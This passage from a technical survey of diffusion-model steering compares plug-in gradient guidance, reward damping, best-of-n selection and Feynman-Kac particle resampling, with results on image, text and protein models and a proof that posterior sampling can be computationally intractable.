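One remedy is to draw more guesses, since the estimate becomes exact as their number, k, grows without limit. Dandapanthula and Boffi proved that this helps very slowly. Samples from the k-guess sampler can be paired with samples from the one-guess sampler so that no pair is farther apart than a constant times √(log k), where the constant does not depend on the dimension. This is because extra guesses only let the sampler favour the better ones, and the most extreme of k normal draws lies at most about √(2 log k) standard deviations from the mean. Doubling this distance limit from its value at 8 guesses takes 8⁴, or 4,096, guesses.

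This caps the improvement but does not give the error of a typical sample. A few guesses could still correct much of a small bias. They are least helpful far from the peak, because the guidance error there grows in proportion to the distance between the clean estimate and b.

The second remedy, which Dandapanthula and Boffi call reward damping, puts the missing denominator back by making the strength depend on time:

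λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λwₜ), with wₜ = vσₜ² / (aₜ²v + σₜ²).

For λ = 1 and v = 1, the guidance strength starts at 1/3 and rises to 1. This schedule recovers the tilted distribution exactly when the model's distribution is normal with the same variance in every direction and the reward is quadratic. It requires no extra network evaluations.

A smaller constant λ can't correct both the mean and the variance. In the example above, λ = 0.44 would move the mean the correct 67% of the way but leave a variance of 0.41 instead of 0.33. λ = 0.55 would give the correct variance but move the mean 77% of the way. Dandapanthula and Boffi also considered samplers that practitioners use for numerical stability, whose finished samples still depend on the starting noise. These samplers have the opposite bias, with too small a shift and too large a variance, and no practical noise schedule of this kind restores the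 target.

For images, v is unknown and differs between directions, so Dandapanthula and Boffi tune it, with v = 0 meaning no damping. In a test with a two-peaked, non-quadratic reward, damping only partly corrected the bunching. An efficient correction is unlikely to exist for every model, because exact tilting is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards, a problem that Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi analyse in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*.

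Removing the randomness from the guess doesn't remove the bias either. *How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats guidance as a deterministic control problem. Its method uses a fast network to jump from xₜ to the endpoint that the unsteered deterministic sampler would reach, and differentiates the reward there. In the normal example, Dandapanthula and Boffi found that this method never overshoots b but still shrinks the variance exponentially. With v = 1, a setting that correctly moves the mean 67% of the way to b leaves a variance of 0.11, a third of the correct value. Damping cannot fix this, because no single time-dependent strength corrects both the mean and the variance.

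### Choosing between distant modes

Most models have many modes, and steering should change how often samples land in each. Exact guidance does this through a weighted sum with one term per mode. A mode's weight depends on how common the mode is, how compatible it is with the current xₜ, and the average of exp(λ r) over the outcomes it contains. A mode with a high enough reward can therefore attract samples from far away. Plug-in guidance has no such weights. Its guesses come from the unsteered model, and nearly all of them land in the mode that xₜ is already approaching.

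Dandapanthula and Boffi proved a sharp version of this for a model whose distribution is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, centred at μ and −μ. The reward is 0 for x ≥ 0 and −R for x < 0, so it favours the positive side.

- Exact steering ends on the correct side with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)).
- Plug-in guidance ends there half the time, for any finite number of guesses.
- Running plug-in guidance n times and keeping the best result succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

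Plug-in guidance fails because this reward is a pass/fail test. Its gradient is zero at every guess, so the sampler runs unsteered. In a simulation with modes at −5 and 5, plug-in guidance was correct 50.2% of the time, compared with 74.0% for best-of-2 and 93.1% for best-of-4, in agreement with the theorem.

Because best-of-n only ranks samples, its success rate does not depend on λ or R. When λR = 5, exact steering produces the correct mode 99.3% of the time, a rate between those of best-of-7 and best-of-8. When λR = 1, exact steering produces it only 73% of the time, so best-of-n with n > 2 produces the correct mode too often.

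With a smooth reward, the failure is a matter of degree. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the step with a smooth bump centred at 3, plug-in guidance favoured the correct mode. In the earlier example with modes at −2 and 2, the plug-in push at the midpoint was stronger than the exact one. So the theorem is best read as a warning about pass/fail tests and about modes too far away for any guess to reach.

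A two-dimensional test lies between these cases. The model draws points uniformly from the 18 filled squares of a checkerboard, and the reward is a smooth bump centred near the middle, with λ = 10. Rejection sampling supplies the exact answer. Dandapanthula and Boffi give the full results on the project page for *Are we really tilting?*:

| Method | Average reward | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
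| Exact tilted distribution | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| Plug-in, 1 guess | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Plug-in, 8 guesses | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best-of-4 with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Plug-in guidance now leaves the samples too spread out, because many of them remain in squares far from the bump. Using eight guesses closes about a quarter of the gap in average reward. Best-of-2 comes close to the exact answer on both measures, while best-of-4 goes well past it unless combined with damping. Close agreement on two measures doesn't establish that the distributions match. The right n also depends on the problem, and with an image model there is no exact sample to compare against when choosing it.

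### Experiments on an image model

Dandapanthula and Boffi also steered FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward measured how much brighter a circle in the top right was than the rest of the picture. Ordinary plug-in guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder the prompt asked for, while damped guidance kept him. Another reward measured blueness. Ordinary guidance removed the orange from a fox's fur, while damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue but left the fox orange. With ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences, ordinary guidance produced an archaeologist without the requested brush, and damped guidance included it.

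Dandapanthula and Boffi made these comparisons by eye, using four images per condition and no measure of realism or variety. They chose the strength and the damping separately for each prompt. They rescaled every gradient to the same length for numerical stability and applied guidance at only five steps, so the formulas for the normal case no longer predict the result.

It is also unclear how much the shape of the damping schedule mattered. At the most common setting, the damping formula lowers the strength λ from 100 to 33 at the start of the run, and λ is still only about 35 when noise makes up 30% of the mixture. So for most of the run, damping is nearly the same as using a lower constant strength.

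The test of mode selection used a prompt for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". A vision-language model judged whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable, and the reward was the log-odds of a yes. The table gives the average probability of a yes over 20 images per method.

| Method | Single image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
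| Plug-in, 1 guess | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Plug-in, 8 guesses | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Plug-in, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the result for ordinary guidance as reward hacking, but the score that guidance was supposed to raise went down. Damping gave the best single images, although its margin over no steering is within the reported uncertainty. With best-of-16 selection, the four methods score nearly the same. Choosing among starting points helped much more than guidance did, at least for this prompt. The same vision-language model supplied the reward and the final score, so the test does not independently check whether people would find the signs easier to read.

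### Misleading gradients

The calculations for the normal case assume that the reward's gradient is reliable, which is often untrue of neural networks. A change too small for a person to see can sharply change a classifier's output, and following the classifier's gradient is an efficient way to find such changes. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* that training-free guidance is especially prone to this problem because it uses classifiers trained only on clean images.

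Classifier guidance is less exposed to small, meaningless changes in the image because its classifier learns from noisy images. Shen and colleagues proved that if a loss's absolute value never exceeds C, averaging the loss over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σₜ gives a function whose slope is at most C√(2/π)/σₜ, even if the original loss has no limit on its slope. At high noise the averaged function is therefore very smooth, and such changes have little effect on it.

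To compare two classifiers, researchers started from random backgrounds and took 1,000 steps along each classifier's gradient, without a diffusion model. With the classifier trained on noisy images, the results looked like the target, a rooster or a goldfinch. The results were unrecognisable with ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean images.

Guidance can fail even when the classifier's loss falls to a low level, as happened in one run aimed at an "indigo bird". Shen and colleagues explain this by treating guidance as optimisation. They proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, guidance steps reliably lower the loss late in the run, when each denoising step changes the image only a little. But those steps may lower the loss by exploiting a flaw in the classifier rather than by making the image look more like an indigo bird.

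Shen and colleagues averaged the gradient over several altered copies of the clean estimate, made by shifting, resizing, recolouring or cutting out parts of it. A change that fools the classifier in one copy is less likely to fool it in all of them. They also adapted the size of each guidance step to the gradient. Together, these changes raised a text-matching score on ImageNet from 25.9 for Yu and colleagues' method to 27.7. The score came from a larger network than the one used for guidance. On faces steered by segmentation maps, FID improved from 38.7 to 33.3. Shen and colleagues concede that misleading gradients cannot be eliminated completely without training.

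The problem is much smaller when the energy is an explicit formula. For human motion, Shen and colleagues defined the energy as the distance to a target plus a penalty for entering an obstacle. No neural network computed this energy, so they left out the altered copies. The adaptive step size alone reduced the obstacle penalty for a walking figure from 7.55 to 0.31.

### What the network predicts

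Guidance also depends on the accuracy of the clean estimate, which varies with what the diffusion network predicts. Many networks predict the noise z, while others predict the clean sample or a velocity that combines the two. If the predictions are exact, the choice makes no difference, because each can be converted into the others. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, studied what happens when the predictions contain errors.

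When a network predicts the noise ẑ, the clean estimate is x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜẑ)/aₜ. This multiplies errors in ẑ by σₜ/aₜ, which is about 10 when aₜ = 0.1 and grows without limit as xₜ approaches pure noise. Velocity prediction multiplies errors by at most 1, and clean-sample prediction leaves them unchanged. Early in sampling, the score also pulls samples only weakly back towards realistic ones, so guidance errors can persist in the final sample.

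The argument depends on how large the errors are before they are multiplied. Noise is easiest to predict when xₜ is almost entirely noise, and if the error shrank fast enough there, the decrease would cancel the multiplication. But Lee and Lee cite evidence that the errors of trained networks stay well above zero at high noise.

Lee and Lee tested the idea on data from two crossed lines, placed in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. Their networks had the same architecture and training and differed only in whether they predicted the clean sample, the velocity or the noise. They applied DPS to each network and counted a sample as realistic if its distance from the lines was within the range that contains 95% of the true data. In 512 dimensions, 93.3% of samples passed with clean-sample prediction, 21.5% with velocity prediction and 0.5% with noise prediction. Guidance may not explain the whole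 difference, because noise prediction also works poorly without guidance in such spaces. Lee and Lee cite an experiment in which identically trained image models had an FID of 372 with noise prediction and 8.6 with clean-image prediction.

In a test at realistic scale, Lee and Lee steered four pretrained ImageNet models, each with an unsteered FID of around 2, towards 143 bird species. One classifier guided the images and another judged the species. They also computed the FID between the steered images and real photographs of the birds. At settings where the second classifier judged about 26.6% of images correct, this FID was 32.9 for the model that predicts clean images, 34.7 for a velocity model and 38.1 for a noise model.

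Under stronger guidance, the noise model reached higher accuracy than the clean-image model (29.6% against 26.0%) but had a worse FID (36.7 against 30.6). Many of its pictures repeated the same poses and dark backgrounds. The fourth model predicts velocity but works directly on pixels, like the clean-image model. Its FID improved from 44.1 to 36.2 under moderate guidance and then worsened to 47.7.

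The noise model and the first velocity model share an architecture, so comparing them comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the prediction target. The clean-image model is larger and works on pixels instead of a compressed representation. Lee and Lee acknowledge that no single comparison isolates this effect, so they rely on several that agree, including tests with two other guidance methods and with butterfly images.

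Lee and Lee's results also cast doubt on older evaluations. Of 17 papers on training-free guidance that they surveyed, 15 reported no measure suited to detecting unrealistic samples. Unrealistic images can still score well on accuracy if the classifier assigns them to the target class, particularly when the same network is used for both guidance and evaluation.

### When guided samples stay near the support

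Strong guidance need not produce unrealistic samples, however. Cao and colleagues proved that guidance towards a class label y keeps samples close to the support under idealised conditions. They steer with the score

∇log pₜ(x) + γ∇log pₜ(y | x),

where γ is the guidance scale. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The data consist of finitely many classes, each filling a bounded, convex region. Convex means that the straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it.
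- The regions do not overlap, and the density of the target class stays above some positive minimum throughout its region.
- The sampler knows the score and the guidance term exactly, and γ is at least 1.
- The denoising steps are small enough. The permitted size may shrink as γ grows.

Then the distance between the sample and the target region goes to 0 as t goes to 0, whatever the starting noise. This holds on every run of the deterministic sampler and with probability 1 for the random one.

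The proof rescales the sample to z = xₜ/aₜ. In the deterministic sampler, z then moves with velocity

[γ(m_y − z) − (γ − 1)(x̂₀ − z)] / σₜ²,

where m_y is the average of the finished samples in class y that could lie behind xₜ. The first term pulls z towards m_y, which lies inside the target region because an average of points in a convex region stays in that region. The second pushes z away from the ordinary clean estimate. Near the target region at low noise, almost every possible outcome belongs to class y, so m_y and x̂₀ nearly coincide and the two terms combine into a single pull towards the region. Division by σₜ² makes this pull ever stronger as the noise vanishes.

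This result does not carry over to arbitrary rewards, because its proof relies on the exact guidance term, which for a label is proportional to m_y − x̂₀. The plug-in gradient of a general reward points in whatever direction increases the reward, which may be away from anything the model can produce. A proof for such rewards would have to show separately that the score pulls samples back.

Class membership is a pass/fail test. With the exact guidance term, every run ends in the right class, but with plug-in guidance the starting noise would determine the class.

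Samples can stay near the support without following the right distribution. The theorem would still hold if every sample landed on the same point of the target region. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that strong guidance drives samples towards the region's boundary. Samples can therefore all look realistic despite the loss of variety that Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated.

Cao and colleagues conclude that strong label guidance distorts images in practice because the score is inaccurate or the steps are too coarse. Their result still holds if score errors are small everywhere, but training keeps errors small only on average over noised training data, and guidance moves samples to places where such data are rare. They name this mismatch as the main obstacle to extending the proof to learned scores. Their simulations with simple two-dimensional shapes suggest that convexity may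 matter less, since guided samples also reached non-convex target regions.

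## Steering by weighting and resampling many candidates

Plug-in guidance is biased, and best-of-n scores its candidates only after finishing them all. Sequential Monte Carlo denoises several samples, called particles, side by side. At a few points along the way, it scores them, copies the promising ones and drops the rest.

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents Feynman-Kac steering, a version of weighting and resampling that much of the recent work builds on. The name comes from the mathematics of reweighted random processes.

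### One resampling step

Suppose four particles have reached the same noise level. Their final rewards are still unknown, so the sampler uses an intermediate reward r̂, usually the reward of the clean estimate. Let the four values of r̂ be 0, 1, 2 and 3, with λ = 1. Each particle's weight is its exp(λ r̂) divided by the sum of exp(λ r̂) over all four. The sampler then draws four new particles from these four with replacement, using the weights as probabilities.

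| Intermediate reward | Weight | Expected copies | Chance of being dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 2.58 | 2% |

The best particle fills all four places 17% of the time. The new particles start with equal weights, and fresh noise from the random sampler gradually separates copies of the same parent.

The effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², where the wᵢ are the weights, is the usual measure of how much variety a resampling step loses. It is 4 when the four weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. In this example it is about 2.1. Its inverse, 48%, is the chance that a given pair of new particles has the same parent. After five rounds with these weights, the chance that a given pair has no common ancestor would be only 4%. With equal weights it would be 24%, so resampling reduces variety even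 when the scores carry no information.

For this reason, many samplers resample only when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles, and otherwise carry the weights forward. The example's effective sample size of 2.1 out of 4 is just above that threshold, so its particles would not be resampled. (Singhal and colleagues use a rule of this kind, though their appendix states the condition in reverse.) The method of drawing also matters. *VASR* (2026) points out that under strong tilting the number of copies of a dominant particle can vary widely from draw to draw. Systematic resampling avoids most of this variation by rounding each particle's expected number of copies up or down, so the best particle in the example would always get two or three.

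*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) tries to restore variety after each resampling with random moves that separate the duplicates but leave the current target distribution unchanged. *Interacting particle guidance for sampling reward-tilted generative priors* (2026) avoids resampling by replacing the weights with an extra push on each particle, computed from the positions of the others.

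Flow models usually sample deterministically, which is a problem for resampling because copies of a particle stay identical to the end. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (Mark, Galustian and colleagues, 2025) adds noise and a matching score term to each step of a flow model, as the random diffusion sampler does.

### Why the potentials must multiply to exp(λ r(x₀))

Let r̂₁, …, r̂ₘ be a particle's intermediate rewards at the m points where the sampler resamples. The last point is t = 0, so r̂ₘ is the actual reward r(x₀). At point j, the sampler weights the particle by a positive number Gⱼ, called a potential.

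Resampling gives each particle, on average, a number of copies equal to its potential divided by the group's average potential. By the end, each path from noise to a finished sample appears in proportion to its probability under the model times G₁G₂…Gₘ. If the product of the potentials equals exp(λ r(x₀)) for every path, then summing over all paths that end at x₀ gives the tilted distribution, p(x₀) exp(λ r(x₀)). With few particles, randomness in the group average causes errors, which vanish as the number of particles grows.

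Weighting by exp(λ r̂ⱼ) at every point would break the condition. At λ = 1, a particle that scored 2 at three points would collect a factor of e⁶ instead of e². Singhal and colleagues consider three potentials that avoid this:

- The difference potential is exp(λ(r̂ⱼ − r̂ⱼ₋₁)), with r̂₀ = 0. It rewards improvement since the last check, and the intermediate terms cancel in the product.
- The max potential is exp(λ × the highest intermediate reward so far).
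- The sum potential is exp(λ × the sum of the intermediate rewards so far).

The max and sum potentials satisfy the condition only if the last potential is exp(λ r(x₀)) divided by the product of all the earlier ones. With that correction, all three potentials have the same limit, but they differ in how early they narrow the set of particles. The table shows two particles at λ = 1 that both end with a reward of 2. One scores 2 at all three points, and the other scores 0, then 1, then 2.

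| Potential | Factors for 2, 2, 2 | Factors for 0, 1, 2 | Odds after two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | e², 1, 1 | 1, e, e | 2.7 to 1 |
| Max | e², e², e⁻² | 1, e, e | 20 to 1 |
| Sum | e², e⁴, e⁻⁴ | 1, e, e | 148 to 1 |

The factors in every row multiply to e² for both particles. But under the max and sum potentials, the slow-starting particle has probably been dropped in resampling before the final correction can raise its weight, and with four particles it can't be recovered.

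Committing early to candidates can help when later scores are unreliable. *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping* (2026) uses the max potential for robot-hand grasping because that potential keeps credit for earlier safe checkpoints.

Singhal and colleagues set the first difference potential, at pure noise, to 1. This leaves an extra factor of exp(−λ r̂) in the product of the potentials, where r̂ is the intermediate reward at pure noise. The clean estimate there is nearly the same for every particle, so the factor mostly cancels. Mark and colleagues' algorithm starts from a previous energy of zero, which makes the product exact.

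The choice of intermediate reward does not affect the limit either, as long as the reward is finite, but it does affect how many particles are needed. The ideal choice is Vₜ/λ, where Vₜ is the function whose gradient gives exact guidance. If the sampler also used that gradient, every particle would keep the same weight and resampling would be unnecessary.

### Results with text-to-image models

Singhal and colleagues steered four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models, using ImageReward as the reward. They used four particles, λ = 10 and the max potential, and resampled at five of the 100 denoising steps. The table shows results on GenEval, which tests how closely images match their prompts. For best-of-4 and steering, the scores are for the particle with the highest reward.

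| Model | One sample | Fine-tuned, one sample | Best-of-4 | Steered, 4 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 | 0.441 | 0.437 | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| SD v1.5 | 0.448 | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| SD v2.1 | 0.510 | – | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.581 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Steering and best-of-4 both beat the fine-tuned models, and best-of-4 alone achieved 77% to 97% of steering's improvement over a single sample. Resampling added more on ImageReward itself, raising SD v2.1's score from 0.89 with best-of-4 to 1.01.

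Singhal and colleagues also emphasise that steered SD v2.1, with about 0.9 billion parameters, beats unsteered SDXL, with 2.6 billion, in less time. SDXL took 11.5 seconds, while the steered model took 9.1 seconds on two GPUs and 17.4 seconds on one.

On SD v1.5, gradient guidance with ImageReward was slower than using four particles without gradients, and it improved scores less. Gradient guidance took 20 seconds per image and raised GenEval only from 0.44 to 0.45, although ImageReward rose from 0.19 to 0.67. Four particles without gradients took 8.1 seconds and reached 0.54 on GenEval and 0.90 on ImageReward. Combining the two methods gave the highest scores, 0.56 and 1.29, but took 55 seconds.

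Four particles fall short of the theoretical limit, as the comparison of potentials shows. Averaged over all particles, SD v2.1 scored 0.616 with the max potential, 0.578 with the difference potential and 0.569 with the sum potential. All three potentials target the same tilted distribution, so the scores would have been equal if they had reached it. The max potential's higher score therefore doesn't mean that it samples that distribution more accurately.

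Steering reduced the variety of images within a run. Singhal and colleagues measured variety as the average squared distance between the images' internal features in an image-recognition network. For SD v2.1 with the difference potential, it fell from 0.295 for independent images to 0.221 at λ = 2 and 0.106 at λ = 10. Even exact sampling would lose some variety, because the tilted distribution is itself narrower. The rest of the loss occurs because resampling copies candidates, so images from the same run share ancestors. A user can avoid this by taking one image from each of several separate runs, which requires several times the compute.

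### Combining resampling with gradients

Resampling can only select from existing particles. When the tilted distribution lies far from the model's own, most unguided particles start in low-reward regions, and *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that much of the computation is wasted. The twisted diffusion sampler, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a gradient to move particles towards high rewards and corrects the resulting bias by weighting the particles.

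Janati, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Briding Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods*, describe how the two parts fit together. Each particle takes a step with plug-in guidance g, the gradient of λ r(x̂₀). The sampler then multiplies the difference potential by the probability density of that step under the unsteered model, divided by its density under the guided one. For the random sampler used here, this ratio is

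exp(−h|g|² − √(2h) g·ξ),

where h is the step size and ξ is the noise drawn in that step. A particle whose noise happened to push it further along the gradient loses weight. With enough particles, this removes the overshoot and the missing variance that Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated for plug-in guidance.

Each particle needs its own backward pass through the network at every step, and Janati and colleagues warn that this can require a lot of computation. They also describe a more basic limit: in high dimensions, a few particles tend to end up with nearly all the weight, and keeping the approximation accurate often requires far more particles. Adaptive resampling and moves that restore variety among the particles only partly help.

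A better intermediate reward can matter more than the choice of potential. Singhal and colleagues steered an ImageNet model towards given classes using four particles and gradients. The twisted sampler's images had an average classifier probability of 0.59 for the intended class. Switching to the max potential raised this to 0.65. Replacing the reward at the clean estimate with a classifier trained on noisy images raised it to 0.88 with either potential.

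Soft value-based decoding, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses no gradients. From the current xₜ it draws k candidates for the next step, picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ r̂), and continues from that one alone. At infinite λ this is best-of-k at every step. Because each choice compares only candidates from the same parent, the sampler does not account for how good the parent was. This biases the samples however large k is, unless an exact Vₜ replaces λ r̂.

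*Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) combines this kind of local choice with resampling across a population. It aims to avoid both the over-optimism of best-of-n and the concentration of weight on a few particles.

Some methods combine gradients and selection without correcting the weights. In *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*, Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025) run four guided candidates and select among them by reward every few steps. With an aesthetic reward, their method reached 1.60 times the unsteered model's score and ran about five times faster than a similar method that used 40 candidates and no gradients, which reached 1.19 times. But its images drifted further from the unsteered model's. On CMMD, a distance between sets of images, it scored 3.24 against the other method's 1.92, with the unsteered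 model at 1. With a reward for matching the prompt, Goyal and colleagues report higher reward and less drift, so gradients do not always increase drift. Without the density ratio, however, the samples are not guaranteed to follow a tilted distribution.

### Text and other discrete data

Resampling needs only the value of the reward, so it works with pass/fail tests, programs that return only a number, and text. Many text diffusion models work by masking. Training hides a growing share of the tokens (words or parts of words), and sampling starts from a fully masked sequence and fills it in over many steps. Resampling can copy or drop a partly filled sequence like any other particle, even though a token cannot move slightly in the direction of a gradient.

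Singhal and colleagues tested a masked model, MDLM, and a continuous-space model, SSD-LM, with three rewards for text quality. They used the difference potential with λ = 10 and resampled 50 times per run. On the measure each reward targeted, four steered particles beat best-of-4 in all six combinations of model and reward, but beat best-of-8 in only two. With GPT-2, an older language model, as the reward, steering lowered the perplexity of SSD-LM's text under a larger version of GPT-2 from 23.2 to 11.0 (lower perplexity means the language model predicts the text better). Best-of-4 reached 13.6 and best-of-8 reached 11.2.

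The advantage was much larger for a rare property. To help testers find harmful outputs, Singhal and colleagues steered MDLM towards toxic text, which it produces 0.3% of the time. Best-of-8 raised the rate to 3.7%, and steering with eight particles raised it to 53.4%. Scoring each particle on 16 possible completions instead of 4 raised it further to 64.7%. The rate was 51.7% when measured with a classifier not used for steering.

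These completions are a weak point of the method. In a single pass, a masked model gives a separate probability distribution for each missing token. Sampling the tokens independently takes little compute but loses the dependence between them. If two blanks should read "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, half of the independent completions will be "San Angeles" or "Los Francisco". With ten such pairs, fewer than one completion in a thousand is valid.

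Christie, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Intermediate Rewards for SMC-based Guidance in Masked Discrete Diffusion*, measured the effect on artificial sequences that imitate the difficulties of protein design but allow everything to be calculated exactly. Some neighbouring pairs of tokens are forbidden, and valid sequences score between 0 and 1 according to how many prescribed patterns they contain. The structure is simple enough to draw completions from the true joint distribution, which are always valid, as well as completions in which each token is drawn independently.

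In one experiment, Feynman-Kac steering used 16 particles and 16 completions per particle, and performance was measured by the best final reward. Whether invalid completions received a reward of minus infinity, received zero, or were ignored, steering with independent completions did about as well as best-of-16 or worse. Steering with joint completions did much better. Independent completions also worked well when invalid sequences received the score their patterns would have earned had they been valid.

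The difference comes from how the particles were ranked. As more tokens were masked, rankings based on independent completions agreed less with the true rankings, except when invalid sequences received the pattern score. A reward of minus infinity also permanently removes a particle that might still have become valid, so even an unlimited number of particles would not guarantee samples from the tilted distribution.

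Christie and colleagues suspect that many published successes involve rewards that depend mostly on single tokens. A toxic word, for example, is recognisable even in an ungrammatical sentence. A laboratory measurement that fails on an invalid protein gives no such partial score. Joint completions would help there, but a trained network needs many passes per particle to produce them. Another option is to mask part of a good finished sequence and refill it, which leaves fewer tokens to guess. The experiments used exact probabilities instead of a trained network, so they isolate the effect of the completions but do not show how large it would be in practice.

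### Combining several models

Weights can also correct the sampling when the target combines several models. For example, a target proportional to p₁(x)p₂(x) favors samples that have high probability under both models. Adding the two models' scores at each step only approximates sampling from this target, because the sum is not the score of the noised product.

For example, suppose both models are standard normal distributions, so their product has variance 1/2. Each model's score is −x at every noise level, so the sum is always −2x. The correct score is −x/(1 − aₜ²/2), which starts at −x during sampling and reaches −2x only at the end. With the summed score, a long run of the random sampler ends with variance 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the deterministic sampler collapses almost to a point.

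Skreta and colleagues introduced Feynman-Kac correctors in 2025 to fix this. Particles follow a convenient combination of scores while their weights accumulate a correction, so the weighted population follows a chosen path of distributions to the target. The method has separate corrections for products of models, for powers of a single model and for the weighted combinations used in classifier-free guidance. In *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, Mattar and Freedman (2026) derived one formula for any suitable function of the models' densities, with an optional reward.

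The method must track each model's density along every particle's path, including paths that follow another model's score. In a test with two overlapping normal distributions and 100,000 particles per model, the samples closely matched the exact target, p₁/(1 + 100p₂). This target is highest where the first model's density is high and the second's is low.

The other test used images of handwritten digits. One model had learned 1s and 6s and the other 1s and 7s, so the same formula should favour 6s. Here Mattar and Freedman had to estimate part of the correction with random probes and cap the log-densities for numerical stability, so the exact theory does not fully apply. They judged the results by eye.

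### Rewards for a whole population

Some goals concern the samples as a group. A user may want varied outputs, or a set of protein shapes whose proportions match an experiment, and no score for a single sample can express this. Howard and Nüsken (2026), in *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models*, replace the average reward with a reward R(q) for the whole distribution and look for the q that maximises R(q) − KL(q‖p), with the strength included in R. Under suitable conditions the solution is

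q*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(Ψ(x, q*)),

where Ψ(x, q) is the rate at which R changes as q gains probability at x. This has the form of the tilted distribution, except that the tilt depends on the answer. When R is simply λ times the average of r, Ψ equals λr and the usual formula returns.

Howard and Nüsken's main example, HIV-1 protease, shows why the dependence matters. A protein model generated the closed form of this enzyme 79% of the time, while experiments suggest 25%. In a simplified version, let q be the closed share and let the reward be R = −5(q − 0.25)². The tilt then lowers the log-odds of the closed form by 10(q − 0.25). At the original 79%, the reduction is 5.4, and applying it as a fixed reward would cut the closed share to 1.7%. The consistent solution is a closed share of about 42%, where the reduction is only 1.7 and balances the penalty for departing from the model.

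In the sampler, each particle's push and weight depend on where the other particles are. Howard and Nüsken proved that the weighted population approaches the target as the number of particles grows. In one dimension, where they could compute the target, the sampler matched it under three noise schedules, while the result of gradient steering alone depended on its strength. For the enzyme, they could compare only the distribution of one distance within the molecule, and it matched an approximate target well.

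The method needs a differentiable reward. Resampling can leave near-duplicates in the final set, which is a particular drawback for images. Howard and Nüsken also acknowledge that gradient steering alone may be enough when a user wants to move a population in the right direction but does not need to match the target exactly.

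## When exact steering is computationally possible

Weighted particles approach the tilted distribution as their number grows, but some models and rewards require far more particles than any computer can handle. Complexity theory shows that in these cases no algorithm can sample the tilted distribution in polynomial time, even approximately. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the dimension d. But for a few simple kinds of reward, an accurate polynomial-time method exists.

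### A one-way function hidden in the data

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) studies how to recover a sample x from measurements y = Ax + noise. Each of the m rows of A measures one linear combination of the coordinates of x, and the noise has standard deviation β. The reward is r(x) = −|Ax − y|²/(2β²), with λ = 1. The paper proves that for some models this steering takes superpolynomial time, longer than any fixed power of d, even though unsteered sampling is fast.

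The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which is the most basic assumption in cryptography. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(s) for a random input s, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output.

To show that steering itself is hard, an example needs a diffusion model whose score a network of reasonable size can compute at every noise level. Otherwise, the difficulty might come from the model. A model whose samples are pairs (s, f(s)), where s is a random string of +1s and −1s, may not meet this requirement. Sampling is easy, since we can draw s and compute f(s), while steering towards a given value of f(s) would require inverting f. But at intermediate noise levels, many different pairs could have produced the same noisy sample, which may make the score hard to compute.

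Gupta and colleagues solve this by storing f(s) in fine detail that a little noise erases. Each sample has two groups of coordinates:

- The first group stores s. Each coordinate is normal with standard deviation 1, centred at R or −R according to the sign of the corresponding entry of s, where R is large.
- The second group stores f(s). Each coordinate is a standard normal restricted to a grid of spacing ε. An entry of +1 puts the grid at multiples of ε, and an entry of −1 shifts it by half a step. With ε = 0.1, the possible values are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on in one case and 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on in the other.

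Noise much larger than ε blurs both grids into the same bell curve, so the coordinates become independent and the score is easy to compute. When the noise is much smaller than R, a network can still recover s from the signs of the first group, compute f(s), and work out the score one coordinate at a time. Since R is much larger than ε, every noise level falls into at least one of these ranges, so a network of polynomial size can approximate the score well at all of them.

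Suppose someone measures the second group with noise well below ε. The measurements show which grid each coordinate lies on and so reveal f(s). The signs of the first group in a steered sample then give an input with that output, so a single steered sample inverts f. Allowing some errors does not make the task much easier, because the theorem also covers samplers that fail on 10% of measurements and, on the rest, place up to 10% of samples more than 0.1 from where they should be.

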